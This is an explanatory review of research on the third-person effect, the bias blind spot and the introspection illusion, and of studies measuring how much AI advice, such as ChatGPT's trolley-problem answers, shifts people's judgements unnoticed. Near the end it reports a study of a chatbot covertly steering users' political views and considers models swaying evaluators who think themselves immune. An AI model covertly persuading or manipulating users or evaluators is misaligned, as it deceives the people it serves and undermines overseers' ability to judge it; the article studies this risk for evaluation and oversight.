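# Why people underrate how much AI persuades them, and what that means for evaluation and oversight

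## What the third-person effect and the bias blind spot are

The third-person effect is the tendency to judge that a message influences other people more than oneself, and to act on that judgement, for example by supporting restrictions on the message. The bias blind spot is the related tendency to see biases in other people's judgement more than in one's own. Researchers developed both ideas well before conversational AI, mostly using news, advertisements and student volunteers. The ideas matter for AI because a chatbot, a writing aid or a shopping assistant can shift what its users think or buy, and the obvious way to find out whether it has is to ask them.

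One way to measure persuasion is to ask people about it. Researchers can ask participants whether a conversation changed their minds, which measures *self-reported influence*, or ask a message's audience or a reviewer how convincing it seems, which measures *perceived persuasiveness*. The other way is to measure the effect without asking participants what caused it. Researchers record a *stated attitude* (what someone now says they think about the issue) or a *behavioural measure* (something the person does, such as choosing, paying or signing). They then compare the result with that of a *comparison group*, participants randomly assigned to no treatment or a neutral one, to estimate what would have happened without the AI's influence. The two approaches would agree if people could always tell when something had influenced them, but more than four decades of psychology research give reasons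 to doubt that they always can.

### Davison's two claims

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). He argued that people exposed to a persuasive message expect it to affect others more than themselves, and that this expectation leads them to act. A message may therefore have consequences through people who only anticipate its effect on others.

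Davison traced his interest in the third-person effect to a story from the Second World War. Japanese leaflets told Black American soldiers at Iwo Jima that Japan had no quarrel with them and that they should surrender or desert. Nothing indicated that the leaflets persuaded the soldiers, yet the Americans withdrew the unit the next day. If the leaflets caused the withdrawal, it was because officers feared how the soldiers would respond to them.

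Monck (2007), in *The Third Person Effect*, quotes a more measurable case from Davison's article. In two surveys in 1945, the Opinion Research Corporation, an American polling firm, asked people whether the mass killing of Jews in Europe had changed their attitude towards Jews in the United States. Nearly four in five said it had not. In one of the surveys, over half of the respondents expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. Davison asked whether people overestimate effects on others or underestimate effects on themselves. He left the question open, and figures like these are not enough to answer it.

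Later researchers settled on a pair of questions: how much would this message influence you, and how much would it influence other people? Subtracting the answer about oneself from the answer about others gives the *self-other gap*. Here are four invented participants who rate a political advertisement from 1 (no influence) to 7 (very strong influence):

| Participant | Influence on others | Influence on self | Self-other gap |
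|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| B | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 3.5 | +1 |

The group shows a third-person effect of one point, although C sees no difference and D shows the reverse, a *first-person effect*. Researchers find this effect for influence that people regard as desirable, which people say affects them more than it affects others.

A gap throws information away. Someone who answers 1 for self and 2 for others has the same gap as someone who answers 6 and 7, and the second person is far more worried about the message. This matters for the claim about conduct. A researcher who predicts support for censorship from the gap alone assumes that

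support = *a* + *b* × (others − self),

so that one more point of influence on others must raise support by exactly as much as one more point on oneself lowers it. Entering the two ratings separately, each with its own coefficient, drops that assumption. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* (2023) cites a check of 14 earlier studies along these lines, in which the perceived effect on others almost always predicted support for censorship more robustly than the perceived effect on oneself. Worry about others seems to carry more of the link to censorship than any sense of being tougher than they are.

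Third-person judgements predict willingness to censor pornography, television violence, violent rap lyrics and advertising for cigarettes, alcohol and gambling. But they did not predict support for restricting press coverage of a famous murder trial, for a commission to regulate political communication, or for censoring an advertisement denying the Holocaust. Richard Perloff, a communication researcher, argued that people act on a perceived effect only if they also dislike the message. This may explain some of the exceptions, but hardly the Holocaust-denial advertisement, which most people presumably dislike. *A systematic review of third person effect* (2025) covered 39 articles on false information and found that, among the effect's consequences, researchers most often studied support for restrictions or media literacy programmes.

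### How large the gap is, and what reverses it

The standard figures come from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Paul, Salwen and Dupagne (2000) combined 121 effect sizes from 32 studies and found an average third-person effect of *r* = .50. This is equivalent to a *d* of about 1.15, where *d* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, using the usual conversion for two groups of equal size, *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²). Sun, Pan and Shen (2008) sorted 372 effect sizes by how desirable it is to be open to the message. The gap was *d* = .86 for undesirable messages and .65 for ambiguous ones. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a *d* of .86 is a gap of about 1.3 points, which is large by the standards of social psychology.

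The effect may look this large partly because of whom researchers recruit. Paul, Salwen and Dupagne found larger gaps in student samples and in non-random samples. Students may think they are smarter than the public, but the researchers also suggested that the finding could result from the field's reliance on students. Asking the same people about themselves and others seems to be a smaller problem. Price and Tewksbury (1996) asked some participants only about themselves, some only about others and some about both, and the estimates were about the same.

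The desirability of the message matters most. If people resist admitting influence because being influenced looks weak, they should admit it freely where it looks good, as with an appeal to spend more time with one's children. Sun, Pan and Shen found only weak evidence of this. The gap for desirable messages was −.17, and its confidence interval included zero. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, suspected that the desirable messages were too varied. A listener may agree with a rap song against violence and still report no influence because they dislike rap. Moser and colleagues therefore kept only advertisements, which are plainly meant to persuade, and found that people reported more influence on themselves than on others when the advertisements were desirable (*d* = −.47), but less when they were undesirable (*d* = .83).

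The −.47 estimate comes from only seven effect sizes. In a second set of 33 effect sizes for public service announcements, the reversal was smaller, at −.16, and it reached that size only after Moser and colleagues excluded studies they thought unsuitable. They also note that the question can be hard to answer. A person who does not drink has nothing to change after a film against drunk driving, and a person who says the film changed their driving admits to having driven drunk. The first-person effect probably exists, but it is weaker and less robust than the third-person effect.

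The gap between the effect people expect a message to have on others and on themselves grows when the others are socially distant. Meirick (2005), in *Rethinking the Target Corollary*, found that people expected cigarette advertisements to affect the public more than their own friends. But how distant respondents felt from a group generally had little to do with the effect they expected, so another factor may explain the pattern, such as the group's likely exposure to the message. In a 1997 experiment, students expected violent and misogynistic rap lyrics to affect young people in New York or Los Angeles more than themselves. Those young people were both far away and, presumably, the ones listening to the music.

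Perceived knowledge also contributes to the effect, because people who feel well informed have a reason to think a message will fool others before it fools them. *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* (2026) notes that earlier research tied the effect to knowledge of the issue, such as health literacy, and suggests that understanding the technology may matter more for AI-generated misinformation. People don't always deny that they are influenced themselves. The 726 respondents in Fu and Li's *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (2026) recognised that AI-generated misinformation easily influences them as well as others.

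### The bias blind spot

Davison's effect concerns messages. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked the same kind of question about flaws in reasoning. In their first survey, 24 Stanford students read neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. The students rated how much they and the average American showed each bias on a nine-point scale. They gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

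Stanford students might think themselves sharper than the average American, so a second survey had 30 students compare themselves with classmates. The gap fell from 1.44 points to 0.80. This survey also asked about three failings that people tend to catch themselves in: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long one's own projects will take). The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though the difference could have been due to chance. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport rated themselves as less prone than other travellers to biases that work unnoticed, but equally prone to biases that people become aware of.

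The biases people did not notice in themselves were mostly also the embarrassing ones, so that pattern may mean either that people deny only the biases they cannot see in themselves or that they deny the ones they do not want to have. Pronin, Lin and Ross tried to separate the two explanations, failed, and concluded that not seeing a bias and not wanting to have it reinforce each other.

Their second study tested whether people would admit to bias after being told about it. Ninety-one students rated themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. On the next page they read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and then had to say how objective measures would rate them. Only 19 of the 79, or 24%, said their ratings had been too flattering. Another 63% said the ratings were accurate, and 13% said they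 had been too modest. A *demand effect*, meaning a change in answers that comes from participants guessing what the researchers want, should have made students more likely to admit the bias, since the page described it as common and students were invited to acknowledge it.

In the third study, pairs of strangers took a sham test of social intelligence, and the experimenter gave one person in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid. Shown both scores and both opinions, participants said that the score had influenced their partner's opinion (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own (3.57). Nearly all of the difference came from the high scorers, who attributed their partners' low opinion of the test to their low scores. The low scorers rated themselves and their partners almost the same. The researchers acknowledged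 that nobody judged a partner with the same score, so participants may have been reacting to disagreement and would have judged a fellow low scorer less harshly.

These were small samples from one university and one airport. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the classmate survey and the denial study with students in Hong Kong and several hundred American online workers. Across 969 people, the blind spot was *d* = −1.00, slightly larger than the original −0.86 (negative values mean that people rated themselves as less biased). Denial after the explanation also replicated, at 79% and 82%. These figures include every participant, while the original included only people who had rated themselves above average, so they do not show that denial has increased.

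One finding changed in the larger sample, where participants also claimed to procrastinate less and plan better than others (*d* = −0.34). The blind spot is therefore larger for biases that people cannot notice, but it also appears for noticeable ones.

The blind spot replicates, but what it measures is less certain. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) found it again across 18 biases and 1,057 participants, and argue that much of it may come from how the researchers' questions lead participants to respond. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people generally, and are then asked how much the average person shows it. Cooperative participants answer "quite a lot", but the description doesn't commit them to any particular answer about themselves. This explanation fared best of the three that Mandel and colleagues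 tested.

A detail in the original studies fits their argument. Between the first and second surveys, Pronin, Lin and Ross changed "people" to "some people" in the descriptions to remove such pressure, and the gap nearly halved. They also changed the comparison group from Americans to classmates, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop. The layout of the questions may matter too. In the last of three large studies in *Bias in bias recognition* (Wang and Jeon, 2020), the asymmetry faded when participants made predictions about themselves and others together.

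### The introspection illusion

Vanity is part of the reason people deny a bias minutes after showing it, but Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argued in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that it is not the whole reason. Another part is the *introspection illusion*, in which people trust their own inner experience as evidence that they are unbiased but judge others by their behaviour.

People can fail to notice what has influenced their judgment, as an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) shows. Students watched a video interview with a college instructor who had an unfamiliar foreign accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant. The students did not notice that his manner had affected their opinion of his accent, and they confidently claimed the opposite, that his accent had made them like or dislike him.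 No student could have discovered this mistake by reflecting harder, because finding it requires comparing the two groups.

*The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) argues that people reach different conclusions about bias in themselves and in others because they use different evidence. People aren't aware of an influence as it affects them. When they look inward, they find honest intentions and no wish to be unfair, and they take this as evidence that they weren't influenced. They pay little attention to what they actually did. To judge other people, they have only behavior, which often reveals bias, and general ideas about how people behave.

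In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, Pronin and Kugler (2007) tested these steps with the sham intelligence test. This time every test-taker received a low score, thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated its validity, and then judged their own bias. Observers also judged each test-taker's bias. The harsher a test-taker was about the test, the more bias observers saw in them (*r* = .48). Test-takers' judgments of their own bias were only weakly related to their harshness (*r* = .17, too weak to distinguish from zero).

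Half of the observers also heard the recorded thoughts, but this made no difference to their verdict, although most people who later checked the recordings considered them genuine. People therefore discount other people's thoughts even when they can hear them, so lack of access to other minds cannot be the whole explanation. In a further experiment, students were asked what it would mean to show bias at a roulette table after a run of red. They could choose a thought (believing that black must be due) or an action (betting heavily on black). The thought was chosen by 68% when the question was about themselves, compared with 42% when it was about someone called Linda.

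People rate their own bias differently when their introspective evidence changes. Pronin describes an experiment in which students read about a plan to mark down university applicants from the north-eastern United States. Students from that region felt irritated and took the irritation as a sign of bias. When the experimenter first remarked that the questionnaire's purple paper annoyed people, these students blamed the paper and rated themselves as less biased, even though their stake in the policy was the same.

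This also helps explain why people admit to bias in the abstract more readily than in any specific instance, as Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) found in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*. In a specific instance, people remember having tried to be fair. Anyone who interviews users will see the same pattern.

Pronin and Kugler tested whether teaching people about the limits of introspection would reduce the blind spot, as this account predicts. Students who had read an article on how little introspection reveals about the causes of behaviour showed no blind spot when they later rated themselves against classmates, in what they thought was an unrelated study. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, left for future research whether such readers also become less biased. There is less evidence for the mechanism than for the blind spot itself. When Mandel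 and colleagues examined the mechanism, they knew of no replication of the finding that people report relying on introspection when assessing themselves and on general behaviour when assessing others.

Intelligence does not seem to protect people from the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who scored higher on several measures of cognitive sophistication had, if anything, larger blind spots, and that the size of someone's blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased they were on reasoning tasks. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) found no relation with verbal scores on the SAT, the American university admission test, but people with higher mathematics scores had slightly smaller blind spots. The two teams used different sets of biases, and both relied on self-reported SAT scores, so the direction of any relation between intelligence and the blind spot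 is unsettled.

### Missing the attempt, missing the effect, ranking oneself above others

Summing all this up as "people don't realise that they are being influenced" conflates three misjudgements, and a person can make any one of them without the others.

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant for headphones, and the company behind the assistant earns a commission on one brand. If the shopper doesn't notice that the assistant favours that brand, they lack *awareness of the attempt*, which means noticing that a system is biased or is trying to steer one. Or the shopper may spot the favouritism, buy that brand anyway, and sincerely attribute the choice to sound quality. If they would otherwise have bought something else, they lack *awareness of the effect*, which means recognising that one's own view or choice has changed as a result. Finally, the shopper may say that such tricks work better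 on other customers. The self-other gap measures this ranking of oneself against others.

The classic studies mostly deal with one of these at a time. Nisbett and Wilson's students failed to notice an effect. They had no persuasion attempt to notice, since the instructor was not trying to change their opinion of his accent, and the finding does not depend on any comparison with other people. Davison's pair of questions measures only how people rank themselves against others, and so do the surveys by Pronin, Lin and Ross. Their denial study comes closer to measuring awareness of an effect, but the influence was the students' own vanity, not a message from outside.

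Each misjudgement also requires different evidence. To show that people missed a persuasion attempt, a researcher has to know that there was one, which is easy when the researcher built the assistant. Showing that people missed an effect requires a comparison group, because a record of one person's views doesn't show what they would have thought otherwise. Measuring how people rank their own susceptibility against other people's takes only two survey questions, which may be why the literature has so many of these rankings. They are also the easiest of the three kinds of evidence to misread. A participant who shifts two points towards a chatbot's position after talking with it, and then answers "no influence" for both themselves and everyone else, has a self-other gap of zero.

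## Checking whether people are wrong about themselves

A self-other gap is a difference between two estimates, and both estimates can be right. Suppose a chatbot argues for a new tax and shifts its users' views by an average of 1 point on a seven-point scale. Here are four invented users:

| User | Actual effect on self | Estimate for self | Estimate for others | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Underrates the effect on self |
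| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Overrates the effect on others |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Both |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | None |

The gap is 0.8 for all four. D may know a lot about tax and really be harder to persuade, but a researcher with only the two estimates cannot tell D from A.

### Why most people can rank themselves above average

D's defence can also work for a whole group. If 60% of participants say they are harder to persuade than the average participant, some of them must be wrong, but they may all have reasoned well. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that perfectly rational people can produce such results, so the results cannot show overconfidence.

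Benoît and Dubra (2007) give an example about driving in *Overconfidence?*, an earlier version of the argument. In it, there are equal numbers of poor, middling and good drivers, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. At first nobody knows which kind of driver they are. By the end of the period, three in five have caused no accident. Using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, each accident-free driver should put the chance of being good at 5/9, of being middling at 1/3 and of being poor at 1/9. Their expected accident risk is then 2/9, well below the population's 2/5. So 60% of drivers rank themselves above average, and all of them have reasoned correctly from what they know.

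The same could be true of persuasion. Someone who remembers few times when another person talked them into something has some reason to think they are hard to persuade. But while drivers notice their accidents, people may not notice when a message changes their minds. Anyone who allowed for this would treat remembering few such times as weak evidence.

The objection is also weaker against estimates in points than against rankings. In the driving example, the drivers who did cause an accident put their risk at 2/3, and all drivers' estimates average to the true figure (3/5 × 2/9 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 2/5). If participants' estimates of how far a message will move them average 0.2 points, but they expect it to move the same group by an average of 1 point, their estimates are inconsistent. This mismatch could arise without any misjudgment if some participants report the most likely outcome for themselves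 ("probably none") instead of an average over everything that could happen. Even a real inconsistency would not show which of the two estimates was wrong.

Benoît and Dubra did not deny that people can be overconfident. *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, by Benoît, Dubra and Moore, reports two experiments designed to meet their objection. On easy quizzes, people overrated their standing in a way that the researchers' model of rational, money-maximising participants could not explain. Persuasion research therefore needs a better test than counting how many people think they are above average.

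### Comparing estimated with measured influence

Researchers can test this by measuring how far a message moved people and comparing that with how far those people think it moved them. The comparison is meaningful only if both figures are on the same scale and the "others" whom participants judge are the group the researcher measured.

*Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2004) found that earlier attempts to check people's estimates of how much they had been persuaded failed because they measured actual and perceived change on different scales. In a 1991 experiment by Albert Gunther, some participants read a negative newspaper article about a police chief and rated him from −9 to +9, while a control group rated him without reading it. Gunther measured perceived change with a separate 19-point question about how much the article changed people's opinions. Someone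 who answered "+2" to that question may not have moved two points on the first scale. The early studies also conflicted, as Gunther found that people's estimates were more accurate for themselves than for others, while Cohen and colleagues (1988) found the opposite.

Douglas and Sutton's solution was to use one attitude questionnaire throughout. After reading a message, participants filled it in four times: for their own current view, their own view before reading, their classmates' current views and their classmates' views before reading. This gives

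estimated influence on oneself = current view − recalled view

measured influence = current view − actual starting view

and the estimate for others works in the same way as the estimate for oneself.

In their first experiment, 65 psychology students in New Zealand answered six statements about gun control, then read a pro-gun text a week later, so each student's earlier answers served as the starting view. The next two experiments used messages for and against fossil fuels, and took the starting view from a comparison group that read nothing. Douglas and Sutton (2008), in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories*, repeated this design with 96 British students and a sheet of arguments that Princess Diana's death was no accident. Participants rated claims such as that the British secret service had killed her or that she had faked her own death.

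| Message | Measured change | Change people saw in themselves | Change people saw in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| For fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Against fossil fuels | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Diana conspiracy theories | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

In all four experiments, people saw less change in themselves than the researchers measured. Their estimates of how much others changed were too low twice and too high twice, and never differed significantly from the measured change. So these participants resemble user A more than user B. But they were right only about how much others changed, not about where others stood. Before reading anything, the gun control students put their classmates at 3.75 on the pro-gun scale, when the class average was 2.67.

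The case is weaker than the table suggests. Measured influence minus estimated influence equals the recalled view minus the actual starting view, because the current view cancels out. People therefore underestimate their own change by exactly as much as they misremember their starting view. The gun control students put their earlier view at 3.04, having answered 2.67 the week before. The Diana readers put theirs at 2.53, while students who had read nothing averaged 1.75. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. For the fossil fuel messages, the figures were 2.24 against 1.91 and 5.85 against 5.63, and neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. Douglas and Sutton report clearer results for these two, but their test treats the comparison group's average as exact, although it came from only a few dozen people.

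The researchers had expected the message against fossil fuels to reverse the error, because people might like to think that a worthy cause had persuaded them. It did not, but readers were already close to the top of the scale, and nobody checked whether they thought the message was worthy.

The standard questions about influence on oneself and on others were a poor substitute for this procedure. Douglas and Sutton asked those questions too, and compared the gap between each person's two answers with the gap calculated from the questionnaires. The two gaps had a correlation of .40 for the message in favour of fossil fuels and close to zero for the other two messages in the 2004 paper.

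### ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) applied the same logic to a chatbot. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they asked it in several separate conversations whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it, and the researchers kept three of each.

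A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents online and showed each of them one of the six answers, chosen at random. Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others read that the same words came from a moral advisor.

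The advice changed judgements in both versions, whichever source the researchers named. A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), gives the percentages for the bridge version. When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger, 63% of participants thought it right to do so, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. When the researchers attributed the advice to a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%.

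Participants also said whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice: 80% said they would have, but only 67% said the same of the other participants. When asked about ethics, 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others, which is the kind of ranking Benoît and Dubra warn about.

The 80% figure could be accurate, because the advice may have changed only about a fifth of judgements. In the bridge version, ChatGPT's advice produced a 38-point gap in approval between the two groups. Suppose that, without advice, 44% of people would have approved of pushing the stranger. Advice in favour then had to change the minds of only 19% of its readers to raise approval to 63%, and advice against had to change only 19% to lower it to 25%. That is close to the 20% of participants across the whole experiment who said that they would have judged differently without the advice.

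Participants were wrong about what they would have thought without advice. Krügel and colleagues used each participant's answer to work out the judgement that person imagined making without it. Because the advice was assigned at random, the two groups would have judged alike on average if they had received none. If people could subtract the advice's influence, their imagined judgements would not depend on which advice they saw. But these judgements followed the advice in both dilemmas and for both sources. The effect shrank measurably only when the moral advisor spoke about the bridge, so people discounted some of the influence in that case. For ChatGPT's advice, the participants who reported a change apparently weren't mainly the ones it had persuaded.

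The biggest weakness is that the researchers analysed only the 767 participants (41%) who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. They had registered this rule in advance, and it makes sense to study people who took in the advice. But participants who approve of the sacrifice may later assume that the advice was for it too. If the advice was against it, they fail the check and are excluded, while those who made the same assumption after reading favourable advice pass. This would make both the actual and the imagined judgements look more dependent on the advice than they were. The published results don't show how often this happened.

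The experiment also used only one type of hypothetical dilemma and a model from 2022. By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer took sides.

The follow-up experiment, run in May 2023 with 1,269 participants in the analysis, reproduced the effect in the bridge version under a similar exclusion rule. With ChatGPT's reasoning included, 70% approved after favourable advice and 27% after unfavourable advice. Krügel and colleagues also tested the recommendation without the reasoning, and the figures were 77% and 23%, not statistically different from the results with reasoning. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it as more plausible when it came with reasons (4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it did not (3.49). A researcher who had collected only plausibility ratings would therefore have wrongly concluded that the reasons made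 the advice more influential.

Neither experiment included people who received no advice, so they cannot show which side's advice had an effect. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, compared 1,814 people in Japan who received advice with 111 who did not. The advice came from GPT-4, a later model, though some participants read that an expert had written it. In the switch version, about half of the unadvised group approved of the sacrifice, and advice moved people in both directions. In the bridge version, 22.5% approved without advice, and advice had no detectable effect. The bridge result conflicts with the American results, and Ikeda suggests that Japanese participants may have been especially resistant to argument about such an unpleasant act. The 111 were not a proper comparison group, because they answered three weeks earlier and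 completed several tasks instead of one.

Ikeda also tested advice on questions that weren't moral ones. People's choices changed when ChatGPT advised them to wait a year for 100,000 yen instead of taking 90,000 yen at once, but not when it advised them to take the 90,000 yen. More people chose a male surgeon with 20 years' experience over a female surgeon with 30 when they were advised to.

Ikeda counted participants as influenced if they said they would have chosen differently without the advice, to find out who was most open to influence. People who worry about making wrong decisions said this more often. But the American participants could not reconstruct the judgements they would have made on their own, so the worriers may be easier to influence or just more willing to admit it.

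### Calculating the share of influence that people miss

When a study randomly assigns opposite advice and asks for imagined unadvised judgements, a researcher can put a number on the failure. Take an invented example in which 65% of participants approve of an action after advice in favour and 25% after advice against. Asked what they would have thought without advice, 60% of the first group and 30% of the second say they would have approved. The advice made a difference of 40 points to actual judgements, and a difference of 30 points survives in the imagined ones:

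unrecognised share = (60 − 30) / (65 − 25) = 75%.

A share of 0% would mean that people subtracted all of the influence, and 100% that they subtracted none. If they overcorrected, the share would be negative. The share describes influence on a group, so 75% does not mean that 75% of the participants were unaware of the influence.

The equivalent for Douglas and Sutton's experiments is the measured change minus the change people saw in themselves, divided by the measured change. This gives 84% for gun control, 65% and 39% for the two fossil fuel messages, and 84% for the Diana theories. All of these percentages are less precise than they look. In the invented example, with 200 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the 30-point difference is about 9 points either way. Even if the 40-point difference were exact, the share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

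The calculation also requires the advice to have some effect on what people think or do. If that effect is close to zero, so is the denominator, and the result is meaningless. In that case, people who say they were not influenced are mostly right. Two experiments from November 2026 show that this can happen with current AI.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants found the chatbots more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. A participant who said the chatbot had convinced them could easily have been wrong about its effect on their donation.

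*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot subtly tried to persuade some users politically. These users were more likely than others to notice the attempt, and they became less willing to recommend the platform or continue using it. Their political views barely moved, so there was little effect for them to notice.

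### Misremembering one's earlier view

In Douglas and Sutton's experiments, people didn't notice that their attitudes had changed because they misjudged what their original attitudes had been. Bem and McConnell (1970) had found the same error much earlier. They had participants argue for a position they did not hold, which tends to shift attitudes towards that position. When participants then recalled their original attitudes, their answers closely matched their new ones.

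Question order might explain such results, since people who have just stated their current view may feel pressure to give a consistent answer about their past one. In the Diana experiment, Douglas and Sutton had some participants recall their earlier view before stating their current one, so their average covers both orders.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, recorded what each person originally thought. At the start of a semester, American psychology students used a nine-point scale to rate how firmly they believed or disbelieved that spanking works as discipline for children. The researchers invited only those with firm views on either side. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, 128 of them read a text on the research that either supported or contradicted their view. They then rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and on a new sheet circled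 the number they remembered choosing at the start of the semester.

Wolfe and Williams scored the answers so that 1 was the firmest version of the student's original view and higher numbers meant the student had moved away from it. Students who read the opposing text started at 2.23 and ended at 4.02, but recalled starting at 3.58. By the calculation above, they missed 75% of their change. In a second experiment with 117 students, the corresponding starting, final and recalled starting scores were 2.18, 3.92 and 3.48, which again gives 75%.

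Part of this would happen without persuasion, because people chosen for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, and anyone who has forgotten an extreme answer is likely to guess something milder. Even students who read a text that agreed with them showed both shifts. In the first experiment, their belief moved from 2.06 to 2.48, and they recalled starting at 2.48. Subtracting those shifts from the other students' figures lowers the unrecognised share to about 68%, and the same correction gives 62% in the second experiment, so most of the change still went unrecognised.

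Careless reading does not seem to be the reason, since students who were better at recognising sentences from the text were no better at recalling their old belief. Wolfe and Williams favour an account by the psychologist Michael Ross, who proposed in 1989 that people rebuild past attitudes more than they retrieve them. They start with what they think now and consider whether they are likely to have changed. On most topics they assume they have not, so the rebuilt attitude ends up close to the present one.

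People do not seem to misremember others' earlier views in the same way. After reading the pro-gun text, students recalled their own earlier views as more pro-gun than they had been, but remembered their classmates' earlier views as slightly less pro-gun than they had first estimated. This made it look as if their classmates had changed their minds and they had not, which is enough to make people think others were persuaded more than they were, even if they have no wish to look strong-minded.

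Faulty memory explains the ChatGPT results less directly. Those participants gave no judgement before they read the advice, so many may have had no earlier view to remember. They had to imagine one, probably with the advice still in mind.

Some training programmes measure learning by asking people at the end how much they knew at the start. Douglas and Sutton warn that this method relies on a memory that the training may have altered. The same problem arises when an evaluator waits until after a chatbot conversation to ask users what they thought before it.

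## Predicting how users, developers and evaluators will judge the risk

An AI system's users, developers and evaluators all have to judge how much it persuades people. Users decide whether to take its advice, developers decide how to train it, and evaluators decide whether its influence is large enough to worry about. All three groups also talk to the system or read what it writes, so it can persuade them too.

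Most of the research is on the public. No published study seems to have measured how much AI developers or evaluators think a model influences them compared with other people, so predictions about those two groups have to draw on research with the public and with other professionals, such as doctors, forensic examiners and political campaigners.

In the table below, "tested directly" means researchers have asked members of the group about AI. "Supported by analogy" means the evidence comes from other people in a similar position, and "untested" means there is no good evidence either way.

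| Group | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Expect harmful AI content to influence others more than themselves | Tested directly, mostly holds |
| Users | Expect to benefit from AI more than others do, and to use it better | Tested directly, holds |
| Developers | Think a model influences them less than it influences others | Supported by analogy |
| Developers | Think their own model is less manipulative than a rival's | Untested |
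| Developers and evaluators | Predict poorly which outputs will persuade people most | Supported by analogy |
| Evaluators | Accept that models can sway evaluators, but see themselves as exceptions | Supported by analogy |
| Evaluators | Lose this confidence when outputs are very hard to judge | Untested |

The predictions about how developers see themselves and their models are based on two findings about the public. People who feel well informed tend to show larger self-other gaps, and few people feel better informed about a model than its developers. People are also prone to the introspection illusion, in which they judge themselves by their intentions but others by their behavior. A developer who never meant a model to manipulate anyone may therefore take that as evidence that it doesn't, while judging a rival's model by its output.

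Believing that the public is easily led would make a developer overrate the risk, while trusting their own good intentions would make them underrate it. The psychology therefore doesn't predict whether developers will think their model more or less persuasive than it is, but it does predict that they will think themselves harder to persuade than other people.

Evaluators differ from users mainly because they look for manipulation. This should make them more aware of a model's attempts to manipulate them, but not necessarily of how much those attempts affect them. An evaluator who spots a model's tricks may wrongly conclude that the tricks failed.

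### Surveys of the public

The clearest result on harmful AI content comes from *Support for deepfake regulation* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025). The study surveyed 1,361 people in Switzerland in September 2023 about deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, video or audio made with AI. Respondents rated the influence of deepfakes on their own opinions at 3.53 and on the opinions of the Swiss population at 4.70. This gap (*d* = 0.77) is close to the average for undesirable messages in older research on the third-person effect.

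Nobody measured how deepfakes had affected anyone's opinions, so both ratings could be accurate. The question was also very general. Someone who had rarely seen a deepfake could reasonably answer that deepfakes had little influence on them.

Surveys in the United States and Taiwan found smaller gaps, but they asked about election campaigns in general, not AI. *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns* (Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke, 2025) reports surveys of about 1,200 people in each country in 2024. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated the influence of campaigns at 3.69 for themselves and 4.44 for voters in general, and Taiwanese respondents rated it at 4.25 and 4.83. Calculated in the same way as the Swiss figure, the gaps are about *d* = 0.53 and 0.47. People may more readily admit that a campaign influences them than that a fake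 does, but the countries and the questions also differed.

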